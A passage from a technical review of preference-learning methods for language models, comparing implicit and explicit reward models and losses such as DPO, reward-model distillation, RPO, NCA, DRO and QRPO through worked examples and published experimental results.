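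Razin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and neither accounted for it. One was that an implicit reward uses hidden vectors from the middle of a response, which might make it less accurate because they reflect only part of the meaning. The gap remained when an explicit model used these vectors too, through an average of all the hidden vectors in the response. It also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

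They also tried a generative reward model, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when prompted with whether the response is correct. Trained on UltraFeedback, it was right on 66.7 per cent of the paraphrased pairs, close to the ordinary explicit model's 68.7 and well above the implicit reward's 57.9. This fits the token explanation, because the generative model, like the ordinary explicit one, processes the whole response before scoring it, although it has no separate layer for the score.

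### Whether a good judge must also be a good writer

Another explanation is based on the generation-verification gap, the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, whereas the policy behind an implicit reward also writes them. It may therefore seem that the implicit reward can become accurate only if the policy learns the harder skill of finding answers.

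Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model is unlikely to generate a correct one. For a task with correct and incorrect answers, multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the target distribution for a reward of δ for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones. The implicit reward of a model with this distribution is exactly δ higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one, so it ranks every such pair correctly. Yet the total probability of correct answers has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

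Suppose this factor is 100 and the reference model writes a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts. The new policy then writes one about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it almost never generates a correct answer even though its implicit reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training produces it, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment.

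One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is simple, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices each, with a correct route as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward was 99.3 per cent accurate and the explicit reward model was 98.0 per cent accurate. Given one attempt per graph, the policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct routes, even for the graphs it had trained on.

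This result does not rule out a related hypothesis about the quality of policies. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why training through a reward model usually gives better policies than DPO. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards and training reaches the optimum.

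They suggest that the routes differ in practice because a simple rule for judging answers is easier to learn from limited data than the complicated policy that is best under that rule. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules, which is a much smaller set. They found the least evidence against this explanation among those they examined in theory and in summarisation experiments with Pythia models. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why RLHF and DPO produce policies of different quality, but their results rule it out as the reason that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

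### Model capacity and limited data

Real networks rarely satisfy the conditions under which RLHF and DPO reach the same policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when a network cannot represent the true reward or the optimal policy. They evaluate each policy using the RLHF objective with the true reward. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training.

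| The reward model can represent the true reward | The policy network can represent the optimal policy | Which method wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF reaches the best policy the network can represent; DPO can fall short |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimal policy; RLHF can fall short |
| No | No | Either can win; they tie if both networks can express the same rewards |

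The four-response example shows how DPO can fall short in the second case. Let β be 1, and suppose the policy network can raise or lower the probability of C but must keep the other three responses in the proportions 4 : 3 : 1. It then can't represent the target, where those proportions are 2 : 3 : 1. Given the true rewards, RLHF's best policy within this limit gives C a probability of 0.414. DPO, trained on unlimited pairs from the reference model, gives C 0.407. The results differ because RLHF averages the rewards of the other responses, whereas DPO averages the probabilities that people prefer C to them.

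The loss in the objective is negligible in this example. Shi and colleagues prove only that some cases have a real gap, and that online DPO does not always close it. In the last row of the table, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO if the two networks can express the same rewards. This is because its training pairs come from the current policy.

Shi and colleagues consider the second case more common in practice than the third, because a policy's task is harder than a reward model's. To give the first token the right probability, the policy must account for the rewards of every possible continuation, whereas an explicit reward model only scores finished responses.

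This difference also affects how much data each method needs, even when both networks can represent what they must learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where d features describe the first token and only k of them affect the reward. An explicit reward model has to find only those k features. The right policy depends on all d, because the probability of the first token reflects both the reward and the expected effect of the second token. To reach the same accuracy, the explicit model needs samples in proportion to k log d, while the policy needs them in proportion to d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, k log d is about 92, so the policy needs roughly a hundred times as many samples if the constants of proportionality are similar.

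The proof assumes that the explicit model's training method favours solutions with few non-zero weights, which the standard reward-model loss does not do by itself. It also assumes that the second token's effect is already known. The result shows that explicit models can need far less data, but not that they always do.

Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of reward with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about the safety and quality of answers. Explicit reward learning was more data-efficient for both safety and quality. GPT-2-large is too small to settle the question for current models, but the result agrees with the large gap that Razin and colleagues found with 2,000 pairs of chat responses.

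### What ranking accuracy reveals about a policy

The accuracy of an implicit reward does not directly measure the quality of the policy it comes from. The two are closely linked in theory, because a DPO-trained policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves.

Accuracy, however, measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. In the four-response example with β = 1, a policy could give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.006, 0.018, 0.97 and 0.006. Its implicit reward puts C first, B and D tied, and A last, so it ranks every pair correctly. But the gaps between rewards are much too large, and the policy scores −0.08 on the RLHF objective, compared with 0.555 for the untrained reference model.

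A correct ranking by implicit reward also does not mean that the policy is more likely to write the preferred response, an objection Meng and colleagues raised when they proposed SimPO. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a tuned model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Four widely used models with 7 billion parameters did so for only 40 to 42 per cent of the pairs in one dataset. Length explains part of this, because people often prefer the longer response, whose length makes it less probable. But even with probabilities averaged over length, the figure was only 53 to 54 per cent.

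Perfect training would not always bring the figure to 100 per cent, because even the exact target can make the preferred response the less likely one, as with D and A in the four-response example. If a share α of people prefers the first of two responses, then in the optimal policy

π∗(y₁|x)/π∗(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β)

For D and A, this ratio exceeds one only when β is below ½. Still, Chen and colleagues calculated that, without the length correction, perfect training would typically have put the four models above 90 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from training, and they found that DPO rarely corrects the reference model's incorrect rankings.

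Chen and colleagues also compared this ranking by probability with the policy's win rate. The two rose and fell together early in training, when the policy was close to the reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far enough from it. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that online policies wrote better responses than offline ones even though they classified the dataset's pairs no better than chance.

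Even with freshly sampled responses, a policy with a lower DPO loss is not necessarily better. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example of two policies with online DPO losses of 0.51 and 0.78. The first wins 54 per cent of comparisons with the original model, while the second wins 67 per cent despite its higher loss.

In reinforcement learning, the spread of an explicit reward model's scores matters as well as their order. Razin and his collaborators showed earlier that a policy improves slowly when a reward model gives its responses nearly equal scores, however accurate the ranking. In the chat experiments, the average gap between the scores of the two responses in a held-out pair was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards.

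Shi and colleagues propose a measure tied more closely to the policy. It is the mean squared error in the reward differences between pairs of responses from the optimal policy for a given reward. Unlike accuracy, it penalises differences of the wrong size, and it tests the reward on responses that the policy is likely to generate. Calculating it requires the true reward, which is available in a controlled experiment but not for human preferences.

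## Training on reward scores instead of preference labels

An explicit reward model estimates how much better one response is than another, which a preference label does not record. Trainers can use this estimate in place of the label in the policy's loss. Training can stay offline because the reward model scores the stored responses once, and the policy then learns from those scores with a supervised loss.

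### What a score adds to a label

In the four-response example with β = 1, C has a reward of ln 4 and A has a reward of 0. If every label favours C over A, DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin between them grows. A loss that penalises any departure from the reward gap is lowest when the margin is ln 4, as it is in the target distribution.

Enough labels on the same pair would lead to the same margin, but most pairs have only one label. A reward model learns from many similar pairs, so it can assign a moderate reward gap even to a pair with only one label.

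Score gaps also add up. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are each ln 2, so the gap from A to C is 2 ln 2. IPO sets the same target gap for all three pairs, which no policy can meet. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the labels are "B over A" and "C over B", IPO separates C and A by twice the target gap. Adding the label "C over A", which agrees with the other two, reduces the separation to four-thirds of the target.

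### Reward-model distillation

Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Fisch and colleagues train the policy so that its implicit reward r̂ reproduces the gaps of an explicit reward model r:

L_distill = E[(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − (r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)))²]

For C against A, this loss starts at (ln 4)², or 1.92, and reaches zero at a margin of ln 4. The pairs need no human labels, so trainers can add as many unlabelled responses as they like. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, because all the scoring is done before the policy's training begins.

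Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as RLHF with the same reward. If the loss is zero on every possible pair, then r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) is the same number for every response to a prompt. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, that number must be −β log Z(x), and the policy is the target distribution. The proof works for any finite reward, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

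It also requires the training pairs to include every possible response to every prompt. This is as unattainable for language as the global coverage DPO needs, so scores alone don't remove the weakness of a fixed dataset.

### Guarding against a wrong reward model

Because a single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible reward models r₁ to r_k and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

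max over π of min over i of { E_π[rᵢ] − E_ref[rᵢ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Subtracting the reference model's average reward makes reward models with different zero points comparable. A small set of reward models may not contain a good one, while a very large set keeps the policy close to the reference model, because some reward model in the set will give almost any change a lower score.

Each reward model defines its own target distribution, and the highest value the policy can reach under that model alone is β times the KL divergence of the reference model from that target. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the cautious solution is the target for which this divergence is smallest. This holds only if the set of reward models also contains weighted averages of its members. Suppose the set contains only two reward models, and the reference model gives two responses equal probability. One reward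 model scores the responses 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. The cautious policy keeps the probabilities equal, which matches neither model's target.

The practical loss is the smallest of the k distillation losses plus γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), where γ is a small weight. In each batch, the policy trains towards whichever reward model it already matches best. The KL term gives some protection even with a single reward model, because it lets the policy fit similar reward gaps that require less movement from the reference model.

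### Training on length-biased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, then used it to relabel every pair and to judge the final policies. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of pairs. To control this bias, they selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. They trained policies based on PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model.

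When the longer summary won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. The best results generally came from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with only the KL term added did no better than distillation, so the reward scores appear to account for most of the improvement.

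The ensemble probably worked because its reward models scored length differently. When the training data favoured short summaries, the reward model that best matched the policy was often one trained on data that favoured long ones. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the source of bias and built the ensemble around it, but trainers often do not know how their data are biased.

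With no added bias, the gains over DPO were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8 per cent of the time, while single-model distillation beat it 65.6 per cent of the time and DPO beat it 64.2 per cent of the time. Compared directly with DPO, the ensemble version won 49.7 per cent of the time and lost 46.9 per cent, while single-model distillation won and lost equally often.

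### A general loss for matching reward gaps

Distillation belongs to a larger family of losses that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe. The general loss of reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) for a pair is

L_RPO = D[r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ‖ η(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))]

where D measures the distance between the two gaps and η rescales the explicit reward. The loss is lowest when the gap in log-ratios equals η/β times the reward gap, so only the ratio of η to β affects the goal.

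Sun and colleagues use two distances between the gaps. The first is half their squared difference. The second converts each gap into a win probability with the sigmoid function and takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities. Under the second, the push on a pair is proportional to the target probability minus the policy's current one. For C against A, this difference starts at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, falls to zero at a margin of ln 4 and is negative beyond it, which reverses the push. Many repeated labels would produce the same average push, so the score acts as a soft label of 0.8 for C.

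The table compares the losses on C against A at three margins, leaving out the factor of one half in the squared loss.

| Margin | DPO, all labels favour C | KL between win probabilities | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 1.92 |
| ln 4 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.506 | 13.06 |

The squared loss penalizes errors on large reward gaps much more than the KL loss does. If the reward gap is 8 and the policy's margin is 5, the squared loss is 9 but the KL loss is only 0.005, because the corresponding win probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.993, are nearly equal. With β = 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is still wrong by a factor of 20. The KL loss therefore fits large gaps less exactly, but it is also less sensitive to unreliable extreme scores.

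RPO reduces to several familiar methods under particular choices of distance and reward gap. With the KL distance and an infinite gap, it becomes DPO, because a label then counts as a win probability of 1. With the squared distance, it becomes IPO if the gap is ½ for every pair, and Fisch and colleagues' distillation if the gaps come from a reward model. Sun and colleagues also derive SimPO for γ = 0 from the KL distance, an infinite gap and a stand-in reference model whose log-probability is proportional to length, but the division by response length has to be added separately.

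### Scores against labels in a controlled test

Sun and colleagues compared these losses using a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, in place of a human judge. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and sampled responses to 120,000 prompts from chatbot conversations. They paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another chosen at random. They then used the same reward model to measure how often each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts beat those of the fine-tuned model.

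| Method | Source of the training signal | Responses per prompt | 8B win rate (%) | 70B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | judge's labels | 2 | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| RPO, KL | judge's scores | 2 | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| RPO, KL | judge's scores | 4 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| RPO, squared | judge's scores | 2 | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| RPO, squared | judge's scores | 4 | 63.8 | 73.4 |
| Online RPO, KL | judge's scores | 4 | 77.9 | 85.5 |
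| Online RPO, KL | learnt reward model | 4 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

DPO and the KL version of RPO differ only in whether they use the size of the reward gap, and using it made almost no difference. However, the labels in this experiment were unusually reliable, because they came from the same judge that evaluated the models and the preferred response was always the best of several. The squared version scored 8 to 9 points lower than DPO, perhaps partly because it is sensitive to large gaps, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

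Using four responses per prompt instead of two did not help either. With more than two, the KL version turns all the rewards for a prompt into probabilities that sum to one and compares them with the policy's, as InfoNCA does. The squared version first subtracts from each reward the average of the others. It is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, when used online.

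Soft labels did better in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026). The method trains an explicit preference model on the offline dataset, then trains the policy on that model's win probabilities. It outperformed other offline methods and roughly matched the performance of iterative DPO, but took about 42 per cent less training time than iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance, since a single label is a noisy sample of people's preferences and an estimated probability averages out some of the noise. Their theoretical guarantee holds only if the preference model is accurate enough.

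### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Training on scores does not determine whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise. These are separate choices:

| | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO | Cal-DPO, APO-Zero, ASFT, NCA with labels |
| Reward scores | reward-model distillation, RPO | NCA with scores |

Cal-DPO, for example, adds two squared errors to a pairwise loss. One pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls the rejected response's towards −1/(2β). Unlike DPO, Cal-DPO therefore penalises a policy that lowers the probabilities of both responses together.

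Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise losses, all trained on preference labels. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3 per cent on Arena-Hard, and every pairwise method scored at least 19.0. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, IPO scored 28.2 and SimPO 27.7, while the pointwise methods NCA and Cal-DPO both scored 23.2. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference (p = 0.014). With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks.

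The difference between pointwise and pairwise methods depended on the model and the task. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results on the same benchmarks were mixed. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, the pointwise method APO-Zero did best, winning 92.6 per cent of comparisons, one percentage point more than the best pairwise method. In mathematics, the two groups performed equally well when used to train Qwen 2.5 7B, but the pairwise methods were consistently better with the 14-billion-parameter version. Scoring responses by log-ratios rather than odds made no consistent difference.

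Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Even when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a pointwise loss can keep shifting the average score of all responses to the prompt. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such a shift, which leaves more capacity for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. On easy tasks the model has more capacity than it needs, and on very hard ones it has too little for either kind of loss to make progress on the difficult pairs.

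We can learn little from the comparison about pointwise losses with well-chosen goals, because all eight methods used only labels. With β = 1, Cal-DPO sets goals of ½ and −½ for every pair. In the four-response example, the target log-ratios are ln 2 for C, 0 for B and −ln 2 for A, so the pairs (C, B) and (B, A) need different goals. A loss that gives both pairs the same goals cannot lead to the target, so wrong goals may account for some of the poor results.

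### How reward-model errors reach the policy

If the reward model's score for a response is too high by e(x,y), the policy that matches the scores exactly is proportional to

π∗(y|x) exp(e(x,y)/β)

An error in the reward scores cancels out if it is the same for every response to a prompt, but any other error changes the responses' relative odds exponentially, with a larger effect when β is smaller. Scoring one response too high by 1 multiplies its odds relative to the others by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

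Suppose the reward model in the four-response example wrongly gives D a reward of ln 4 instead of ln 2. With β = 1, D's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.182 and C's falls from 0.4 to 0.364, although C's score is correct. With β = ½, D's probability rises from 0.077 to 0.25.

Errors can do more damage in online training because they can cause over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues saw this when they trained a reward model on the judge's labels and used it in place of the judge. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell. The 70-billion-parameter policy beat its starting model only 52.2 per cent of the time, whereas a policy trained with DPO directly on the same judge's labels won 82.2 per cent of the time. Offline distillation gives the policy less chance to find overrated responses, since it uses scores only for stored ones. Sun and colleagues did not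 test offline distillation with the learnt reward model, so their experiment does not show how much it would help.

*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies a weakness of offline distillation, which is that the reward model can contradict the labels in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage from a bad reward model by mixing its estimate with the label. If the label favours C but the reward model gives it only a 0.3 chance of winning, an equal mixture gives 0.65, which still favours C. However, the same mixture would turn a correct estimate of 0.8 into 0.9 and raise the target margin from ln 4 to ln 9, moving the policy away from the correct target.

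### The constant that reward gaps leave free

Even perfect scores do not determine the policy's probabilities if training uses only the differences between scores. The policy that minimised the DPO loss on C and A while moving most of the probability to D also has zero distillation loss on that pair. Scoring B as well would fix the ratio of the probabilities of A, B and C at 2 : 3 : 4. But probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, with 0.91 for D, fit this ratio as well as the target's 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 0.1 for D.

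In general, scores for K responses to a prompt determine K − 1 gaps and leave one constant undetermined. Fisch and colleagues' KL term discourages the policy from lowering the probabilities of all the stored responses together, but it pulls those probabilities towards the reference model's, which differ from the target's.

The target log-ratio of a response is r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), so the missing constant is log Z(x). A pointwise loss could use this log-ratio as its target and so determine the probability of each scored response, but it would need a value of Z(x) for every prompt.

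## Turning reward scores into exact target probabilities

The logarithm of the target distribution gives every response a goal of its own:

log π∗(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

The reference model supplies the first term, a reward model supplies r, and the trainer chooses β, so log Z(x) is the only unknown. For C in the four-response example with β = 1, the goal is −1.609 + 1.386 − 0.693 = −0.916, which is the logarithm of 0.4. A trainer who knew Z(x) could fit the policy by ordinary regression, with the loss

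L = E[(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − βℓ(y))²], where ℓ(y) = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

This pointwise loss needs only one scored response at a time, and it rises if C and A move away from their goals together.

### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the target probabilities unchanged, because r/β and log Z(x) rise by the same amount. A reward model's zero point is therefore irrelevant, even if it differs from prompt to prompt.

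Rescaling the rewards does change the target, because multiplying them all by a has the same effect as dividing β by a. For example, doubling the four rewards at β = 1 gives the same targets as halving β to ½. A reward model trained on comparisons has a natural scale because the differences between its rewards are log odds. Ratings from 0 to 10 have no such scale, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the ratings.

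### How an error in Z spreads

The normalising constant is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so it can be estimated from a sample. Suppose the trainer has scores only for A and C. Their factors are 1 and 4, so the sample mean is 2.5 instead of 2. C's target becomes 0.2 × 4/2.5 = 0.32 instead of 0.40, and A's becomes 0.16 instead of 0.20. C is still correctly twice as likely as A, but both targets are 20 per cent too low. A policy that matches these targets leaves a total of 0.52 for B and D instead of 0.40. If the sample were A and B, the mean would be 1.5 and their targets would be a third too high.

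Estimates get much worse when β is small. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, work out the error for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a large enough number n of sampled responses, the standard deviation of the estimated log Z(x) is about

√((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

For σ = 1 and β = 1, a hundred responses bring this down to 0.13. For β = 0.1, a common setting, exp(σ²/β²) is e¹⁰⁰, so a usable estimate would take more than 10⁴⁰ responses for each prompt.

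Z(x) is hard to estimate from samples because a few extremely good responses dominate the average. With normally distributed rewards, most of Z(x) comes from responses about σ/β standard deviations above the mean. For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is ten standard deviations, and the reference model would write something that good about once in 10²³ attempts. A realistic sample misses these responses, so the estimate of Z(x) is usually far too low and every target probability far too high. Rewards with an upper limit cannot have such a long tail, so the normal distribution overstates the problem for them.

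### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, derive two losses by turning the problem into one of guessing where a response came from. For InfoNCA, imagine K responses to one prompt, of which one comes from the target distribution and the rest from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that response i is the odd one out is proportional to π∗/π_ref, which is exp(rᵢ/β)/Z(x). The constant is the same for all K responses and cancels:

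pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

Putting the policy in place of the target distribution gives qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), and training makes the two sets of probabilities agree:

L_InfoNCA = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

p is 0.8 for C and 0.2 for A. With two responses, as β approaches zero, the higher-scoring response's p approaches 1 and the loss approaches DPO's. The optimum is ℓ = r/β plus any constant, so InfoNCA avoids estimating Z(x) only because, like DPO, it does not fix the absolute level of the probabilities.

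NCA asks about one response at a time. A fair coin decides whether the response comes from the target distribution or the reference model. The probability that it came from the target is π∗/(π∗ + π_ref), or σ(r/β − log Z(x)), and the policy's version of this probability is σ(ℓ). Fitting one to the other means minimising

−E_π∗[log σ(ℓ)] − E_ref[log σ(−ℓ)]

Nobody can sample from the target distribution, but responses from the reference model can stand in for its samples if each has the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). Chen and colleagues estimate Z(x) from the K stored responses, which gives

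L_NCA = −Σᵢ [pᵢ log σ(ℓᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−ℓᵢ)]

The first term raises a response's probability and the second lowers it. At the start of training, a response becomes more likely if its pᵢ is above 1/K. The two terms balance when exp(ℓᵢ) = K pᵢ, which is exp(rᵢ/β) divided by the mean of that quantity over the K responses. For C and A these values are 1.6 and 0.4, so training with NCA on this pair leads to exactly the faulty targets of 0.32 and 0.16.

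More training data does not remove the error if K stays the same. If every batch contained two fresh responses from the reference model, the best policy under NCA would give C a probability of 0.275, because the errors in the estimate of Z(x) are correlated with the rewards in the batch. With four responses, the probability would be 0.331, and only a large K brings it close to 0.40. The responses also have to come from the reference model. Other language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, the dataset Chen and colleagues used, so the sample mean estimates a different constant.

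In practice, Chen and colleagues also multiply ℓ by another coefficient, here called b, in both losses. In InfoNCA this only replaces β with bβ. The derivation of NCA requires b = 1, and with a smaller b the probabilities NCA trains toward sum to more than one across all responses. In the four-response example with b = ½, they sum to 1.3 even if Z(x) is exact. The UltraFeedback experiments used b = 0.01 by default, so NCA's results there are not evidence that training reached the exact target.

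### NCA's likelihood curves and results

Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell during training under DPO and InfoNCA but rose under NCA, both with reward scores and with preference labels.

They compared the methods by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, each rated by GPT-4. GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers on MT-bench, a set of test conversations, and on the original AlpacaEval. Human raters compared answers to the MT-bench prompts with the DPO model's answers.

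| Method | MT-bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

NCA did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, and InfoNCA, which does not fix the level, beat NCA on both automatic benchmarks. In human evaluation, DPO with three pairs per prompt scored within about a point of NCA, so part of NCA's advantage over ordinary DPO probably comes from using more of the responses. When Chen and colleagues raised K from two to four, the average score for NCA and InfoNCA across both benchmarks rose from 81.9 to 83.5. This is consistent with the argument about estimating Z(x),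 but InfoNCA also improved, even though its optimum does not depend on that estimate.

NCA's advantage was clearest in reasoning. Here the training data were preference-labelled pairs, about 220,000 from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, and 340,000 from UltraFeedback. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of reasoning, code and mathematics from 24.5 to 25.5, while NCA raised it to 35.7. Nearly all of NCA's lead came from three collections of elementary word problems. DPO scored higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (61.7 to 60.8), and on the HumanEval programming test (31.7 to 26.8). With Mixtral, a larger model with eight 7-billion-parameter experts, DPO lowered the average from 56.3 to 50.1, while NCA raised it to 57.9.

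Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good responses are rare and the policy should stay close to them. They think DPO may suit general instruction-following better. The reasoning results support keeping preferred responses likely, but they don't test exact targets, because the labels contain no reward sizes. With labels, NCA's target for the preferred response in every pair is exp(bℓ) = 2. At b = 0.1, the value used in these experiments, every preferred response should become 1,024 times as likely.

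### DRO and the learned constant

A second network can learn the constant while the policy trains. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, call this direct reward optimisation (DRO). Its loss is

L_DRO = ½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − βℓ(y))²]

where V(x) is the second network's output and should end up equal to β log Z(x). Each training example is a prompt, one response and a score, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such feedback is far more plentiful than comparisons, which developers usually have to pay for.

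Richemond and colleagues prove that the exact target and the correct V(x) are the only solution with zero loss, provided the data include every response the reference model could write. Zero loss means π = π_ref exp(r/β)/exp(V/β) for every response. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, V(x) must equal β log Z(x).

Without such coverage, the argument fails. Suppose the data contain only C and A. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 has zero loss if V is 3.69, which corresponds to a Z of 40. The second network has absorbed the fall in both probabilities. If V fits the current policy perfectly, DRO's loss becomes half the variance of r − βℓ over the responses to each prompt. That is a quarter of Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss, averaged over independently drawn pairs, so it constrains only the gaps between responses. With one response per prompt, V(x) could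 absorb any change in that response's probability, except that the network must also fit similar prompts.

A wrong V(x) does lasting damage if the trainer keeps it fixed. In online reinforcement learning, subtracting any number that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged, but this no longer holds for stored responses. Richemond and colleagues bound the error of the resulting policy π_V by

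|log(π_V/π∗)| ≤ (2/β) max |(V′ − V)(1 − π_V/μ)|

where μ is the distribution of the stored responses, V′ is the value that would fit π_V best, and the maximum is over responses. The bound is zero if V is right, or if the responses come from the trained policy itself.

Setting V too high lowers a response's goal but can raise its probability. If all four responses are sampled in proportion to their reference probabilities and V is fixed at ln 2.5 instead of ln 2, the goals sum to 0.8, so no policy can meet them all. The policy that minimizes the loss gives C a probability of 0.459, above both its goal of 0.32 and the correct 0.40, because much of the missing 0.2 goes to C, where adding probability increases the loss least.

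Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO beat the fine-tuned starting models in 78.9 and 81.5 per cent of comparisons, respectively. It won 63.4 and 57.5 per cent against Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on responses labelled individually as good or bad. DRO was trained on the reward values, while the KTO labels recorded only whether each reward was above or below the batch average. The study did not include DPO, and it provides little evidence about much larger models.

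The second network uses more memory and computation. When the policy and V(x) shared one network, the win rate over the starting model dropped from 76.6 to 55.5 per cent in shorter runs.

### Quantile rewards with a known constant

Z(x) depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference model. In the four-response example, a response sampled from the reference model has a reward of 0 with probability 0.4, ln 2 with probability 0.4 and ln 4 with probability 0.2, so Z(x) is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. B and D have the same reward, so only their total probability affects Z(x). If we knew the reward distribution, we could calculate Z(x) without sampling.

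Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, changes the rewards so that we do know it. It replaces each reward with its quantile, the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher:

q(x,y) = P(r(x,y′) ≤ r(x,y)), with y′ drawn from the reference model

A response that beats 90 per cent of the reference model's output has a quantile of 0.9. If the rewards are continuous, a tenth of the reference model's responses have quantiles below 0.1, half have quantiles below 0.5, and so on, so the quantiles follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The average of exp(q/β) is then an integral that anyone can solve:

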